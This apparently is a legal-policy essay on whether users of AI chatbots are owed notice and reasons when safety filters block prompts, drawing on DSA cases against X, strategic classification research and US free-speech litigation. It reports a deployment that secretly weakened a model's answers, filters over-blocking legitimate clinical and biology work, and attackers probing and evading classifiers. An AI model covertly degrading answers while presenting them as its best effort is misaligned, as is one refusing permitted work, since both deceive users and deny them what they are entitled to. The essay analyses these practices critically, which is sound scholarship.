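An early court test of these duties concerned a restriction much like a silent block. Danny Mekić, a Dutch legal academic and privacy activist, had a paid account on X, formerly Twitter. In October 2023 he posted a link to a news report on criticism of an EU plan to scan private chats for child sexual abuse material. X's automated system flagged the post and restricted his whole account. His name stopped appearing in suggestions, and his posts stopped appearing in search results and in the timelines of people who did not follow him. He learned of the restriction from other users.

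X answered his enquiries with a stock email saying that a specialist might reply "in select cases". X later claimed to have sent a general description of its automated checks in November. In January 2024, after he had sued, its lawyers confirmed which post had triggered the restriction. By then, X had decided that the post broke no rule and had lifted the restriction.

On 5 July 2024 the Amsterdam District Court (2024) found that none of these messages satisfied Article 17. The stock email did not mention that X had restricted the account. The November message, if it arrived at all, was far too general, and the January letter did not explain how to challenge the decision. X argued that it hosted too many posts for individual explanations to be proportionate. The court replied that large platforms have greater duties under the DSA, and that X had offered no evidence for its claim. Leerssen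 (2024), in *The DSA's first shadow banning case*, adds that a company must give reasons even if the user does not ask for them, and that Article 17 has no general exception for proportionality. An AI company subject to Article 17 would therefore struggle to argue that it blocks too many prompts to explain them.

Mekić gained little from winning this point. The court declined to declare that X had acted unlawfully, because he now knew the reasons and had not claimed that their absence harmed him. It did award him $1.87, but for breach of contract. The sum was the part of his subscription that covered the restricted period. X's terms let it withdraw paid features at any time and for any reason, which the court held was unfair to consumers. The court also ordered X to give him a proper contact point, with a penalty of €100 for each day of delay. Larger awards are possible under other laws.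 Leerssen mentions a Belgian politician who won €27,279.03 from Meta under the GDPR over undisclosed restrictions.

Mekić's own GDPR case, which the Amsterdam District Court (2024) had decided one day earlier, produced more information. According to Pinsent Masons' *Dutch court emphasises need for transparency in digital moderation decisions*, the court ordered X to explain the automated decision and provide insight into its reputation scores, labels and internal moderation records, with a penalty of €4,000 a day. X offered some material if Mekić signed a confidentiality agreement, but he refused, and the court later upheld the penalties.

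X eventually released the moderation notes with large parts blacked out. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on these redactions on 14 April 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered X to disclose user data*, 2026). According to ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026), the judges read the full notes and considered the redactions section by section. They rejected X's general claim that showing a user the labels on his account would help people evade its systems. But they let X withhold employees' names. They also let it withhold the exact times of automated actions, because bot operators could exploit knowing how fast the systems respond.

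Users of AI products are worse off than Mekić in one way. Other people noticed that his account was missing, and anyone could confirm it by searching for his name. Leerssen points out that subtler restrictions, such as showing a post to fewer people, are much harder to prove. Nobody else sees a silent block in a private chat, and a user who gets a deliberately weakened answer has no full answer to compare it with. Notice from the company therefore matters more for chatbots than for social media.

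### ChatGPT as a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. The threshold is 45 million average monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI had declared 159.1 million, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). From January 2027, OpenAI will also have to assess and reduce the service's systemic risks, undergo yearly independent audits, and give regulators and researchers access to data.

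None of these added duties entitles a user to reasons for a refusal, but they could help indirectly. OpenAI must assess risks to fundamental rights, and the Commission could decide that frequent wrongful blocks are such a risk.

Whether users are owed reasons depends on what kind of service ChatGPT is. The Commission called it "a hybrid service that qualifies as an online search engine" (quoted in Pinsent Masons, *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU*). On the same day, it designated Reddit and Roblox as platforms because their users can create and share content publicly (Euronews, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*, 2026).

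A search engine is an intermediary service, so OpenAI must have a contact point, publish its restrictions and report on its moderation. But the duty to send reasons applies to hosting services, and the duty to handle complaints applies to platforms. The DSA does not assign search engines to any of its basic types of intermediary. If search engines are not hosting services, ChatGPT could be in the DSA's strictest tier without OpenAI having to send a statement of reasons for a blocked prompt.

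It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) notes that the 159.1 million are users of its search function, while the chat often answers without searching the web. The decision does not appear to separate the two. Vermeulen and Lemoine compare ChatGPT with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network and not for its messaging. They think the chat function could at least count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. But if the designation covers only search, the status of a blocked question could depend on whether ChatGPT would have searched the web to answer it, which the user cannot know.

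### Whether a chatbot is a host

Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, argue that ChatGPT is a hosting service as well as a search engine. Users provide prompts, and ChatGPT stores them so that users can continue old conversations. Lorente and Gardhouse think users implicitly request this storage, because the chat could not work properly without a record of what came before. They find support in the DSA's preamble, which uses the phrase "direct request" for spreading information to the public but no such strong wording for storage.

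The implied request is the weakest step in the argument, because by the same reasoning almost any service that stores what its users type would count as a host. Such a request is also harder to infer when someone picks a temporary chat, which OpenAI keeps for 30 days, because that person has chosen not to have a lasting record.

The argument works better for custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that paying users set up with their own instructions and files. Creators clearly ask OpenAI to store this material, and they can list their custom GPTs publicly for others to use. Lorente and Gardhouse conclude that custom GPTs meet the definition of a platform, but accept that ordinary prompts do not, because nobody spreads them to the public. So even if they are right, a user whose ordinary prompt was blocked could claim a statement of reasons but could not use the complaints system or the outside dispute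 body.

Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) also concludes that ChatGPT's search function is a hosting service, because it stores users' feedback to personalise results. That reasoning does not obviously cover a blocked question, which is not feedback.

The contrary view is that a chatbot mainly produces information of its own. Lorente and Gardhouse cite Hacker and colleagues (2023), who argue that users request information from a model but can hardly be said to provide it. A company can also lose its status as a host if it stops being neutral, for example by promoting its users' content, and writing the content itself is even less neutral. In Verfassungsblog's *Beyond Intermediaries* (2026), Marco Bassini and Andrea Palumbo likewise argue that users provide only the prompt, so a chatbot company may be closer to a publisher than to an intermediary. They would still like the DSA's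 risk rules to cover such companies, which in exchange would receive the DSA's protection from liability for illegal content.

Much of this disagreement arises because Lorente and Gardhouse concentrate on the prompt and their opponents on the answer. Both sides accept that the prompt comes from the user. The narrowest reading that fits both positions is that Article 17 can cover a blocked prompt but not a blocked answer. The pharmacist would then get reasons only if the filter stopped the question, although either block might appear on the screen as "Something went wrong."

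The model providers read their own duties narrowly. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) states that only "some aspects" of Claude.ai, its chat service, fall within the DSA, and its figures exclude moderation of the rest. The report lists prompt classifiers among the protections that also apply to the parts Anthropic considers outside the DSA. The moderation it describes for the parts Anthropic considers covered includes blocking web addresses in search and acting against accounts.

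OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, updated in May 2026, lists the enforcement actions the company may take, such as limiting an account, stopping a user from sharing something or hiding a custom GPT. The list does not include refusing a prompt. For the listed actions, OpenAI says it "may notify" the user with reasons, and it accepts appeals by email. Both companies describe classifiers that they run themselves, so neither document shows how a separate vendor or its customers would interpret the DSA.

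### Whether a blocked prompt is a restriction

Even if a chatbot is a hosting service, Article 17 would apply only to the restrictions it lists, two of which could describe a blocked prompt.

One is a restriction on the visibility of information provided by the user, including removing it or disabling access to it. The pharmacist provided the question, and the filter kept it from the model. But the pharmacist can still see it, and it was never meant for other readers. It seems unnatural to stretch "visibility" to cover what a model receives.

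The other is a suspension of the service "in whole or in part". This fits better, because the pharmacist asked for an answer and the service withheld it. The Amsterdam court's decision offers some support. When X argued that Mekić could still use the main functions of his account, the court held that this did not excuse the loss of the others. The support is indirect, because that was a ruling on the contract, and the court applied Article 17 on the ground of visibility. A court might also hesitate to call a single refusal a suspension, because every refusal would then need a formal statement. Leerssen suggests that if Article 17 became too onerous, judges might exempt the measures with the least impact. A single blocked prompt would be an obvious candidate. The case for calling fallback a suspension is stronger when it moves a user to a weaker model for the next hour.

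The company must also have acted because the user's information was illegal or broke its terms. In Mekić's case, X's system had only suspected a violation, and X later found none, yet the court held that he was owed a statement. This suggests that a software firm would probably fail if it argued that it never accused the pharmacist of anything and only blocked a text that scored above a threshold. A user blocked by a false positive should also be owed a statement, provided that the filter was enforcing the company's terms. It is less clear whether a statement is owed when a filter blocks harmless questions as a precaution because the answers might be misused.

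Account suspensions raise fewer doubts, because Article 17 names them. But the article does not fully solve the problem of account flags, because OpenAI may have no contact details for the person behind a blocked safety identifier. It would then have no duty to send that person a statement of reasons, even if Article 17 otherwise applied.

Articles 14 and 15 are easier to apply to prompts. They use the DSA's definition of content moderation, which includes measures that affect users' ability to provide information. A prompt filter plausibly fits that definition. If so, a chatbot company that counts only as a search engine would still have to describe its filter in its terms and publish indicators of its error rate. Users would know the rule and how likely a mistake is, but would get no explanation of their own refusal.

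With an outside classifier, the duties would fall on the deployer, because the vendor has no direct relationship with the pharmacist. The DSA avoids one problem with the lending model because it protects anyone who uses a service, including people at work, so the pharmacist would count as a recipient even though the hospital pays. But the software firm would owe a statement of reasons only if it were a hosting service, and it would have a good argument that it is not one if its assistant stores no conversations.

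### A statement of reasons for the pharmacist

For the pharmacist to get the full set of rights, lawmakers would probably have to extend the rules for hosting services and platforms to AI assistants. The software firm would then have to replace "Something went wrong" with something like this:

> An automated safety filter stopped your question before the assistant could answer it. Our terms do not allow requests for methods of self-harm (section 4). The filter treated your question as such a request because it asked for a lethal dose and did not mention a patient or a prescription. We blocked only this question, and your account is not affected. If you think this is a mistake, you can complain here for free within six months, and a trained member of staff will oversee the decision. You can also go to a certified dispute body or to court.

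The pharmacist would learn which rule the firm applied, that a machine made the decision, and that the account is safe. The firm would find it harder to explain why the question broke the rule, because it typically receives only a category and a level from the filter. It could argue that naming the category is as precise as is reasonably possible. But "Blocked due to policy violation" would almost certainly be too vague, given the Amsterdam court's view of X's general description of its checks.

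The complaint, like a dispute under credit law, would come too late for this patient, but it could still help the pharmacist's colleagues. A reviewer at the software firm may be unable to retrain the vendor's classifier, but can often raise the blocking threshold for hospital customers. But the firm would have to keep blocked questions for the full six months or ask the pharmacist to resend this one.

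## The case for withholding reasons from attackers

The statement of reasons drafted for the pharmacist would also go to anyone who typed the same question, including someone who meant to use the answer to kill. A filter that reads only text can't give reasons to one and withhold them from the other. People who worry about this want companies to tell blocked users less, and in some cases nothing.

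Their argument is stronger for AI products than for loans. A loan application takes time and carries the applicant's name, whereas a program can send thousands of variations of a prompt with little effort. An attacker needs only one to get through and can then share the wording. The possible harms are also unequal. An honest user who gets no reason usually loses a few minutes, while a biology filter is meant to prevent help with a weapon. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) argues that sophisticated attackers know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. A precise account of what looked suspicious would help them more than it would help a student with a homework question.

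Reasons also work differently in lending, where a borrower who learns that debts caused the refusal can pay them off and become a better risk. Rewording a prompt changes nothing about the person who wrote it. If the pharmacist mentions the prescription, she adds a true and relevant fact, but a false claim would have the same effect on the filter.

Machine learning research supports the general concern. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019) found that some kinds of explanation let an outsider copy a model with far fewer queries than they would need using its answers alone.

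### When people know the rule

Computer scientists study this problem under the name *strategic classification*. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2016), in the paper that gave the field its name, describe a game with two moves. An organisation chooses a rule *f* for sorting people. A person whose true features are *x* sees the rule and decides which features *x′* to present, choosing them to make

*f*(*x′*) − *c*(*x*, *x′*)

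as large as possible. Here *f*(*x′*) is the value of the result the person gets, and *c*(*x*, *x′*) is the cost of the change. If acceptance is worth 1 and refusal 0, a person who would otherwise be refused will change their features whenever that costs less than 1. The organisation should therefore choose a rule that still sorts people by their true features after everyone has responded to it.

Suppose a filter blocks any request that scores above 0.70 for harm, and detailed reasons help attackers reword their requests to score 0.15 lower. A request that would have scored 0.80 now scores 0.65 and gets through. To stop the same requests as before, the vendor must lower the threshold to 0.55. The filter will then also block honest requests that score between 0.55 and 0.70, unless their senders reword them too.

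Tightening a filter to prevent gaming also burdens honest users. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2019) shows that when an organisation tightens its rule against gaming, people who deserved a good result have to spend more effort to get one. The burden can be heavier for groups who find it harder to make the necessary changes. With a text filter, that might include people writing in a second language. The security argument can therefore be made on behalf of honest users. If giving reasons forces a filter to block more widely, many people may lose access so that a few can have explanations.

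But secrecy doesn't always make a rule more accurate. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies people who cannot see the rule and try to infer it from past decisions. If they guess wrong, the organisation makes more mistakes, because it designed its rule for people who knew it. The paper calls this increase in error the "price of opacity" and gives a condition under which secrecy leaves the organisation worse off. These models cover people who face a single decision, so we can infer little from them about an attacker with thousands of attempts. They do apply to the pharmacist, who left out the prescription because nothing on the screen suggested that it mattered.

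Security engineers have an older objection to secrecy. The nineteenth-century cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs held that a cipher should stay safe even if the enemy knows how it works, as long as the key is secret. This principle doesn't fit classifiers well because they have no key. Their valuable secret is where the line between allowed and blocked text runs, and every response reveals a little of it. A practical version of the objection still applies, because a persistent attacker can find much of the line by trial and error. Secrecy then mainly affects the honest user who asks once, gives up and learns nothing.

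Secrecy also hides the company's mistakes. Anthropic asks users to report wrongly blocked requests and says these reports help it narrow its safeguards. A user who doesn't know about a block can't report it. The company can still look for errors by sampling its traffic, but a reviewer who reads only the pharmacist's question has no more information to judge it by than the filter had.

### How much each answer reveals

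Responses to a blocked user can be compared by how much information they contain. A *bit* is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If there are *n* possible answers, one answer carries at most log₂ *n* bits.

| What the user learns | Possible answers | Most it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a block occurred | 2 | 1 bit |
| Which category, once a request is blocked (Anthropic, June 2026) | 5 | 2.3 more bits |
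| Which category, once a request is blocked (Anthropic, November 2026) | 6 | 2.6 more bits |
| A score to two decimals, from 0.00 to 0.99 | 100 | 6.6 bits |
| Three main reasons from a list of 50 | 19,600 | 14.3 bits |

In June, Anthropic's developer documentation listed four categories, and a refusal could also come with no category, so there were five possible labels. By November, Anthropic had added a general category. The list of 50 reasons in the last row is an invented example to show how quickly specific reasons add up. A reason written in free text has no fixed limit.

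Most responses reveal less than the maximum of one bit. If a filter blocks one request in a hundred, learning whether it blocked an average request provides about 0.08 bits, because the user could have guessed the answer. An attacker can get closer to one bit by sending requests whose outcomes are hard to predict.

The number of attempts an attacker can make matters more than these differences. Seven block-or-not answers can carry as much information as one two-decimal score, and ten can distinguish 1,024 possibilities. Hiding the score therefore does little against someone who can send thousands of requests for free, but it does more if each attempt costs money or risks an account ban. Amazon's newer service returns numeric scores to deployers and not to their users, but an attacker may be able to get them by opening a developer account.

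The number of bits in a response limits how much it can reveal but does not measure how dangerous it is. A single bit confirming that a dangerous request will get through could matter a great deal, while a detailed score for a cake recipe helps nobody do harm.

A category reason is most informative when the filter has misread the request, so it tends to help honest users more than attackers. Someone who asks for help with a pathogen learns almost nothing from the label "biology", while the pharmacist, who thought the question was about checking a prescription, learns a lot from the label "self-harm". The exception is an attacker who has disguised a request, because the label reveals that the disguise failed. Specific reasons don't favor honest users in this way, because they describe the features of the text that anyone would need to change.

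### Fable 5's hidden safeguard

In June 2026, Anthropic tried withholding even the single bit. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a general-use model, and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted for a few trusted partners. Anthropic ran the safeguards itself, but anyone who used Fable 5 through another company's product was subject to an outside classifier.

Most of the new safeguards were visible. When a classifier detected a request about cybersecurity or biology, for example, Anthropic's apps switched to a less capable model and told the user. Anthropic described the exception in its 319-page system card, the document in which a developer reports its safety tests (quoted in Willison, 2026). For requests aimed at developing frontier language models, such as building the infrastructure to train them, Anthropic would keep the user on Fable 5 but make its answers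 less effective by altering the prompt or adjusting the model itself. The card stated that "these safeguards will not be visible to the user". The company estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

Anthropic's stated reason was that recent models could speed up their own development. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to build competing models, but the companies most willing to break the terms would ignore the ban. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reports that after the protests began, the company also said it did not want foreign adversaries to use Claude to improve their chips.

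Protests started within hours of the release, and Goldman (2026) collected several in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to the best models underhandedly. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the claim that AI safety was an excuse for monopoly.

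Some critics objected to the restriction itself as much as to the secrecy. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI complained that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else. Making the safeguard visible would not satisfy him. Lambert, by contrast, considered the hidden safeguard the damaging part. In *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, he found the visible filters frustrating and apparently quite sensitive, but accepted that Anthropic was within its rights to use them.

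Anthropic reversed the policy on 10 June, the day after the release. "We made the wrong tradeoff," it said, and apologised. It promised that flagged requests would switch visibly to Claude Opus 4.8 and that developers using the API would get a reason for each refusal. It made both changes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), as revised on 11 June, describes the visible version, and the developer documentation from that month includes a refusal category for frontier model development, though the category is the only reason developers get.

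Anthropic also explained why it had hidden the safeguard. In a statement from its developer account, reproduced by Willison, it wrote, "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust". It said making them robust takes time, whereas hidden safeguards could target a narrower set of requests and let the company launch quickly with very few false positives. A spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more false positives as Anthropic refined the classifiers. This is the strategic classification argument applied to a real product. If attackers can see where the classifier draws the line, the company has to block a wider range of requests.

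Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, accepts this reasoning but still rejects the policy. A visible switch between models shows attackers what does and doesn't trigger the classifier, so the classifier has to cover more ground. But hidden safeguards affect everyone who suspects that one might be at work. Mowshowitz thinks a visible switch in 0.3% of cases, ten times as many as with hidden safeguards, would be far less disruptive than having 3% of queries come from people who wonder whether Claude is quietly sabotaging them. The 3% is a supposition, but the concern is plausible because language models also make ordinary mistakes, and a user who knows that some weak answers are deliberate can't tell which ones.

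Such suspicion is also hard to dispel. Many people responded that the true share must have been much higher than 0.03%, and outsiders had no obvious way to check. Covert changes can also introduce faults. According to the revised system card, early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures in the model. Anthropic says it tracked signs of distress in the model during development and that the launched version did not increase them, but a user who encountered a similar failure caused by a hidden safeguard would probably take it for an ordinary error.

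### What happened to the visible safeguards

Anthropic's argument implies that visible safeguards must block more legitimate work. The months after the reversal offer mixed evidence.

The frontier development classifier seems to have caused few problems. By September, Anthropic listed it among the categories with low measured volumes of false positives. This is some evidence that the visible version did not have to be broad, but it is not decisive. Anthropic gave no figure comparable to the original 0.03%, and a classifier for a rare kind of request can produce few false positives in total even if many of its blocks are wrong.

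Anthropic deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, so that people in other fields could use the model while it worked on a more precise classifier. In August it rewrote the rules that define what the classifier should catch, consulted experts and retrained it. In the company's tests, biology-related switches to a less capable model fell by about 85%. Users could see every switch before and after the update, so much of the classifier's original breadth came from haste and not from showing users the switches. The update would only partly help the pharmacist, because Anthropic says that it helps with clinical tasks but that toxicology requests the company considers dual-use still go to a less capable model.

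In cybersecurity, by contrast, the safeguards became stricter. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced on 12 June that the company had to disable both models, after the government learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) attributes the discovery to researchers at Amazon. Access returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding. *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports user complaints that the model was more restricted than before, including on basic biology.

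This supports part of the security argument, because honest programmers suffered because of a gap that someone else found. Anthropic maintains that the technique exposed only routine defensive work that weaker models could also do. Neither account suggests that notices or reasons helped Amazon's researchers find the gap.

Anthropic also describes an alternative to secrecy, which it calls a safety margin. It sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that an attacker who gets slightly past the line reaches only harmless material. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. The harm to honest users resembles that in the invented example above, where the threshold fell from 0.70 to 0.55. But here users can see the blocks, complain about them and press the company to reduce the margin, as happened in biology.

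Another alternative is to make repeated attempts more expensive, since a fee that is trivial for one question becomes substantial over a hundred thousand. In June, a refusal that arrived before any output was free and did not count against a developer's usage limits. By November, such refusals did count, and Anthropic had begun charging for those in three categories, including biology and frontier development, to "disrupt attempts to circumvent Anthropic's safeguards at scale".

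Anthropic also keeps customer data from Fable for 30 days to investigate attacks. This may leave a record to examine if an honest user complains.

### Where the law limits reasons

Banking law has the clearest precedent for refusing to explain. In the United States, the Bank Secrecy Act bars a bank and its staff from telling anyone involved in a transaction that the bank has reported it to the authorities as suspicious. In the UK, under the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, a bank employee who reveals such a report can go to prison for up to two years if the disclosure is likely to prejudice an investigation. A customer whose account is frozen or closed may therefore get no useful explanation, even from staff who know the reason.

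These bans protect investigations, because a suspect who learns of one can move the money or destroy evidence. That purpose is narrower than that of a general policy of silence about AI filters, since most blocked prompts lead to no investigation. The closest equivalent is an account flag that the company has referred to the police, and a ban on revealing the referral would still allow the company to tell the user that the account is restricted.

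British law has recently moved towards requiring more explanation when accounts are closed. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *Bank account closures* tells banks they don't have to explain why they closed an account, though it can help to do so. This guidance is undated and may describe the older position. Regulation Tomorrow's *The Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (2025) summarises the new rules, which cover open-ended contracts made on or after 28 April 2026. A provider that ends one must normally give 90 days' notice instead of two months', with a "sufficiently detailed and specific" explanation. According to Linklaters' *New rules to protect against de-banking*, it must also tell the customer how to complain.

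Gherson's *De-banking update* explains that the rules don't apply where a bank must close the account to meet its obligations on financial crime. Lawmakers thus made giving reasons the default and excused banks only where another law required the closure. A similar rule for AI would require the company to show why a particular kind of block needed secrecy. But a customer whom the bank wrongly suspects of money laundering is among those who most need an explanation, and the exception may make them the least likely to get one.

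The Digital Services Act also lets platforms withhold reasons for restricting deceptive high-volume advertising. The Act's preamble gives bots and fake accounts as examples of the manipulation involved, so the exception depends on how people behave rather than the subject they write about. A similar exception for AI would let a company stop explaining blocks to an account that sends hundreds of near-identical versions of a refused request, while a pharmacist who asks once would still get reasons.

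Elsewhere, the Act separates what the public sees from what regulators see. Very large services must publish their audit reports, but they may remove information that would create significant security vulnerabilities if the regulator gets the full version. Courts can draw similar distinctions, as the Amsterdam Court of Appeal did with X's redacted moderation notes and the CJEU did with trade secrets in Dun & Bradstreet.

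Governments also withhold reasons on grounds of national security, as Anthropic found two days after its own reversal. The letter ordering it to restrict Fable 5 gave no specific details of the government's concern. Anthropic called for a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It could at least work out the probable cause of the order, review the report and train a new classifier, and it had access to the officials responsible. A user who gets a bare refusal from a chatbot has far fewer ways to find out what went wrong.

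### Notice without reasons

Under a moderate version of the security argument, companies would disclose every block but not always explain it. Anthropic and OpenAI have both adopted this position for their models' own refusals. Anthropic's constitution for Claude (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, lets Claude decline without giving reasons. But Claude must be open about declining and must not pass off a watered-down answer as its best effort. It should also tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, so that they can look elsewhere. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the equivalent document for its models, allows refusals and partial answers without reasons but forbids presenting a deliberately weakened answer as a full one.

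Neither document was written for a separate filter, so Anthropic could argue that the original Fable 5 safeguard, which it imposed on the model from outside, didn't break the rule. The user would still have received a weakened answer presented as a normal one, which the constitution forbids Claude to give.

A notice that a safety filter blocked a request gives attackers little help when the block is an outright refusal. An attacker who gets no answer already knows that the request failed, and learns from the notice only that the cause was a filter rather than a software fault or the model itself. To hide a block from an attacker, a company has to supply a substitute answer that looks genuine. That may work where the attacker can't easily test the answer, but someone who asks for help with code can run it and see how well it performs.

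Convincing substitutes are also the most dangerous kind of block for honest users. If the pharmacist sees "Something went wrong", they can look up the dose in a reference book, but a deliberately vague or incomplete answer might lead them to approve the wrong dose. Anthropic used hidden weakening only for AI development, where a bad answer is more likely to waste time and money than to injure a patient, and it abandoned even that almost at once.

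Under the moderate rule, the pharmacist would see something like this:

> A safety filter stopped your question before the assistant could answer it. We can't tell you what triggered the filter. Your account is not affected. If you need this information for your work, you can use another source, or contact the hospital's support desk and quote reference 48213.

This is much less than lenders or social media platforms have to provide, and the pharmacist wouldn't know that mentioning the prescription might help. But it would save the pharmacist half an hour of reloading the page. Adding the category, self-harm, would make the misunderstanding obvious and weaken security only slightly.

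The reference number would let the hospital confirm who asked and why, which the filter couldn't do. The software firm could then look up the blocked question, if it had kept a record, and raise the threshold for the hospital without telling anyone which words had triggered the filter. Anthropic and others run programmes on a similar principle that give verified professionals wider access.

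## The case for audits and choice of service over individual rights

A reference number helps the pharmacist only if someone at the software firm has time to look up the question. Suppose the firm's assistant receives a million requests a day and the filter blocks one in a hundred. Reviewing all 10,000 blocks at five minutes each would take more than 800 staff hours a day, much of it spent on questions users had already rephrased or forgotten. People who think this is wasteful want companies to measure how often the filter makes mistakes and correct it for everyone. Users who are still unhappy can switch to another service.

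Sampling takes much less staff time, since a random 1,000 blocks could be reviewed in about 83 hours. The share of mistaken blocks in the sample would usually be within three percentage points of the true share, whether the filter had blocked 10,000 requests or ten million. Complaints can't provide that figure, because people who complain aren't typical and nobody complains about a silent block. If the sample contained many clinical questions about doses, the firm could raise the threshold for all its hospital customers at once.

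### Moderation as administration

In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022), the legal scholar Evelyn Douek argues that social media regulators should focus on the decisions that matter most, which are made "upstream of any individual case". Most regulators and academics picture moderation as a kind of court, in which moderators apply rules to one post after another, so they assume that holding a platform accountable means giving each user a court-like review. Douek calls this picture misleading and incomplete, and describes the whole activity as "mass speech administration" (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2022). According to a review in Jotwell, the lesson is that regulators should learn from administrative law instead of judicial process.

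The pharmacist's case fits this description. Before anyone typed the question, the vendor had decided what counts as a self-harm request, and the software firm had chosen a threshold and written a useless error message. An appeal would review one refusal but leave the definition, threshold and message unchanged. Anthropic's August update to its biology classifier probably helped biologists more than successful appeals could have.

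Kate Klonick, another legal scholar, replied to Douek in *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men* (2023). In the passage quoted on the paper's Berkman Klein Center page, she objects that calling some things systemic and others not isn't systems thinking. Her objection applies here because an individual complaint is also information about the system. A reviewer who samples blocked prompts has no more context than the filter had, so sampling without complaints could undercount the mistakes that a complaint like the pharmacist's would reveal.

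### Explanations as compelled speech

In the United States, requiring individual explanations also raises a constitutional objection. A law that makes a company explain every refusal forces it to speak, and the company may stop moderating if explanations are too expensive.

Courts have considered this argument in disputes over two 2021 state laws. Florida required large platforms that removed or altered a user's post to send the user, within seven days, a "thorough rationale" and an explanation of how they became aware of the material. Texas required platforms to give the reason when they removed a post and to deal with any appeal within 14 days. NetChoice and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), two trade associations whose members include Facebook and YouTube, sued to block both laws.

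The federal appeals courts both applied *Zauderer* (1985), a case about a lawyer's advertisements, to the explanation duties. It lets the government require factual disclosures from a business if they reasonably relate to preventing deception and aren't unduly burdensome. The Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, thought explaining "millions" of decisions a day was too burdensome and likely to discourage moderation. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, thought the platforms only had to "scale up" the complaints process they already ran. It also held that moderation isn't speech, but its ruling on explanations didn't depend on that.

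The Eleventh Circuit objected to only some kinds of disclosure. According to a list in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Florida's *Order Denying Summary Judgment* (2026), the appeals court considered the duties to publish moderation standards and to announce changes to them constitutional. This roughly matches the line a follower of Douek would draw between disclosure about the system and explanations to individuals.

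In *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court vacated both appeals court rulings without deciding whether the explanation duties were constitutional. Because the associations had challenged the laws as a whole, the lower courts should have asked, for every service the laws cover, whether the required explanations "unduly burden expression". Just Security reads the majority opinion as leaving lawmakers room to require factual disclosures. The Washington Legal Foundation expressed disappointment in *Moody v. NetChoice; NetChoice v. Paxton* (2024), having argued that the *Zauderer* precedent applies only to advertising and that explanation duties should face a stricter test. Justice Clarence Thomas also wanted to reconsider *Zauderer*.

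Justice Samuel Alito, joined by two colleagues, doubted that explaining removals was as burdensome as the platforms claimed. Many platforms already do so in Europe under the Digital Services Act, and he suggested that the lower courts check whether this had chilled their speech. He also questioned why YouTube would moderate less if it had to disclose the basis of decisions that its software makes automatically.

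Both cases are still unresolved. In Florida, the trial judge refused on 18 June 2026 to rule for either side without a trial. The parties are still following the parts of the original injunction that the Eleventh Circuit upheld, so the explanation duty is not in force. The Texas case returned to the trial court in November 2024, according to CCIA's *Litigation to Protect Online Speech*, and enforcement was on hold as of August 2025 (CCIA, 2025).

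Neither law clearly applies to a blocked prompt. Florida's definition of a platform is broad enough that it might include a large chatbot, but its explanation duty covers users' posts. If a state wrote such a law for AI products, the burden would depend on what the law required. An automatic notice with a category would add almost no burden, but requiring a specific reason for each block, or a human to hear each appeal, would raise the Eleventh Circuit's concern again.

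### Whose speech a refusal is

The free-speech argument also requires that a refusal be someone's speech. The majority in *Moody* thought platforms express themselves when they apply their own standards to the posts in a feed, but suggested that carrying direct messages might be different. A chatbot's refusal is not quite like either, because it is private like a message but withholds an answer the company's own product would have written.

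The deployer has a good claim to be the speaker if it chose the filter's categories and threshold and wrote the refusal. In a separate opinion in *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett reasoned that if people decide to exclude a message and build an algorithm to delete it, the algorithm carries out their protected choice even when no person checks each deletion. When Anthropic's classifier blocks a request in another company's product, the same reasoning suggests that Anthropic is the speaker, because it made the rule.

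It is also possible that a classifier's refusal is nobody's speech. Barrett asked whether a human makes an expressive choice when a platform's owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and leave the tool to decide what that means. Alito added that platforms which outsource curation entirely "can hardly claim that their compilations express their own views". A software firm that buys a filter and leaves it on the default settings is in much the same position, and the vendor could say that it only supplied a score.

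The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Florida took a middle position, holding that the First Amendment applies when human standards and algorithms shape a feed together, but that a platform's reliance on algorithms can affect how much regulation is acceptable. Thayer (2026), an advocate of regulation, goes further in *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment* and argues that chatbots have weak protection. Thayer cites *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a judge, ruling early on whether the case could proceed, was "not prepared to hold" that a chatbot's output is speech.

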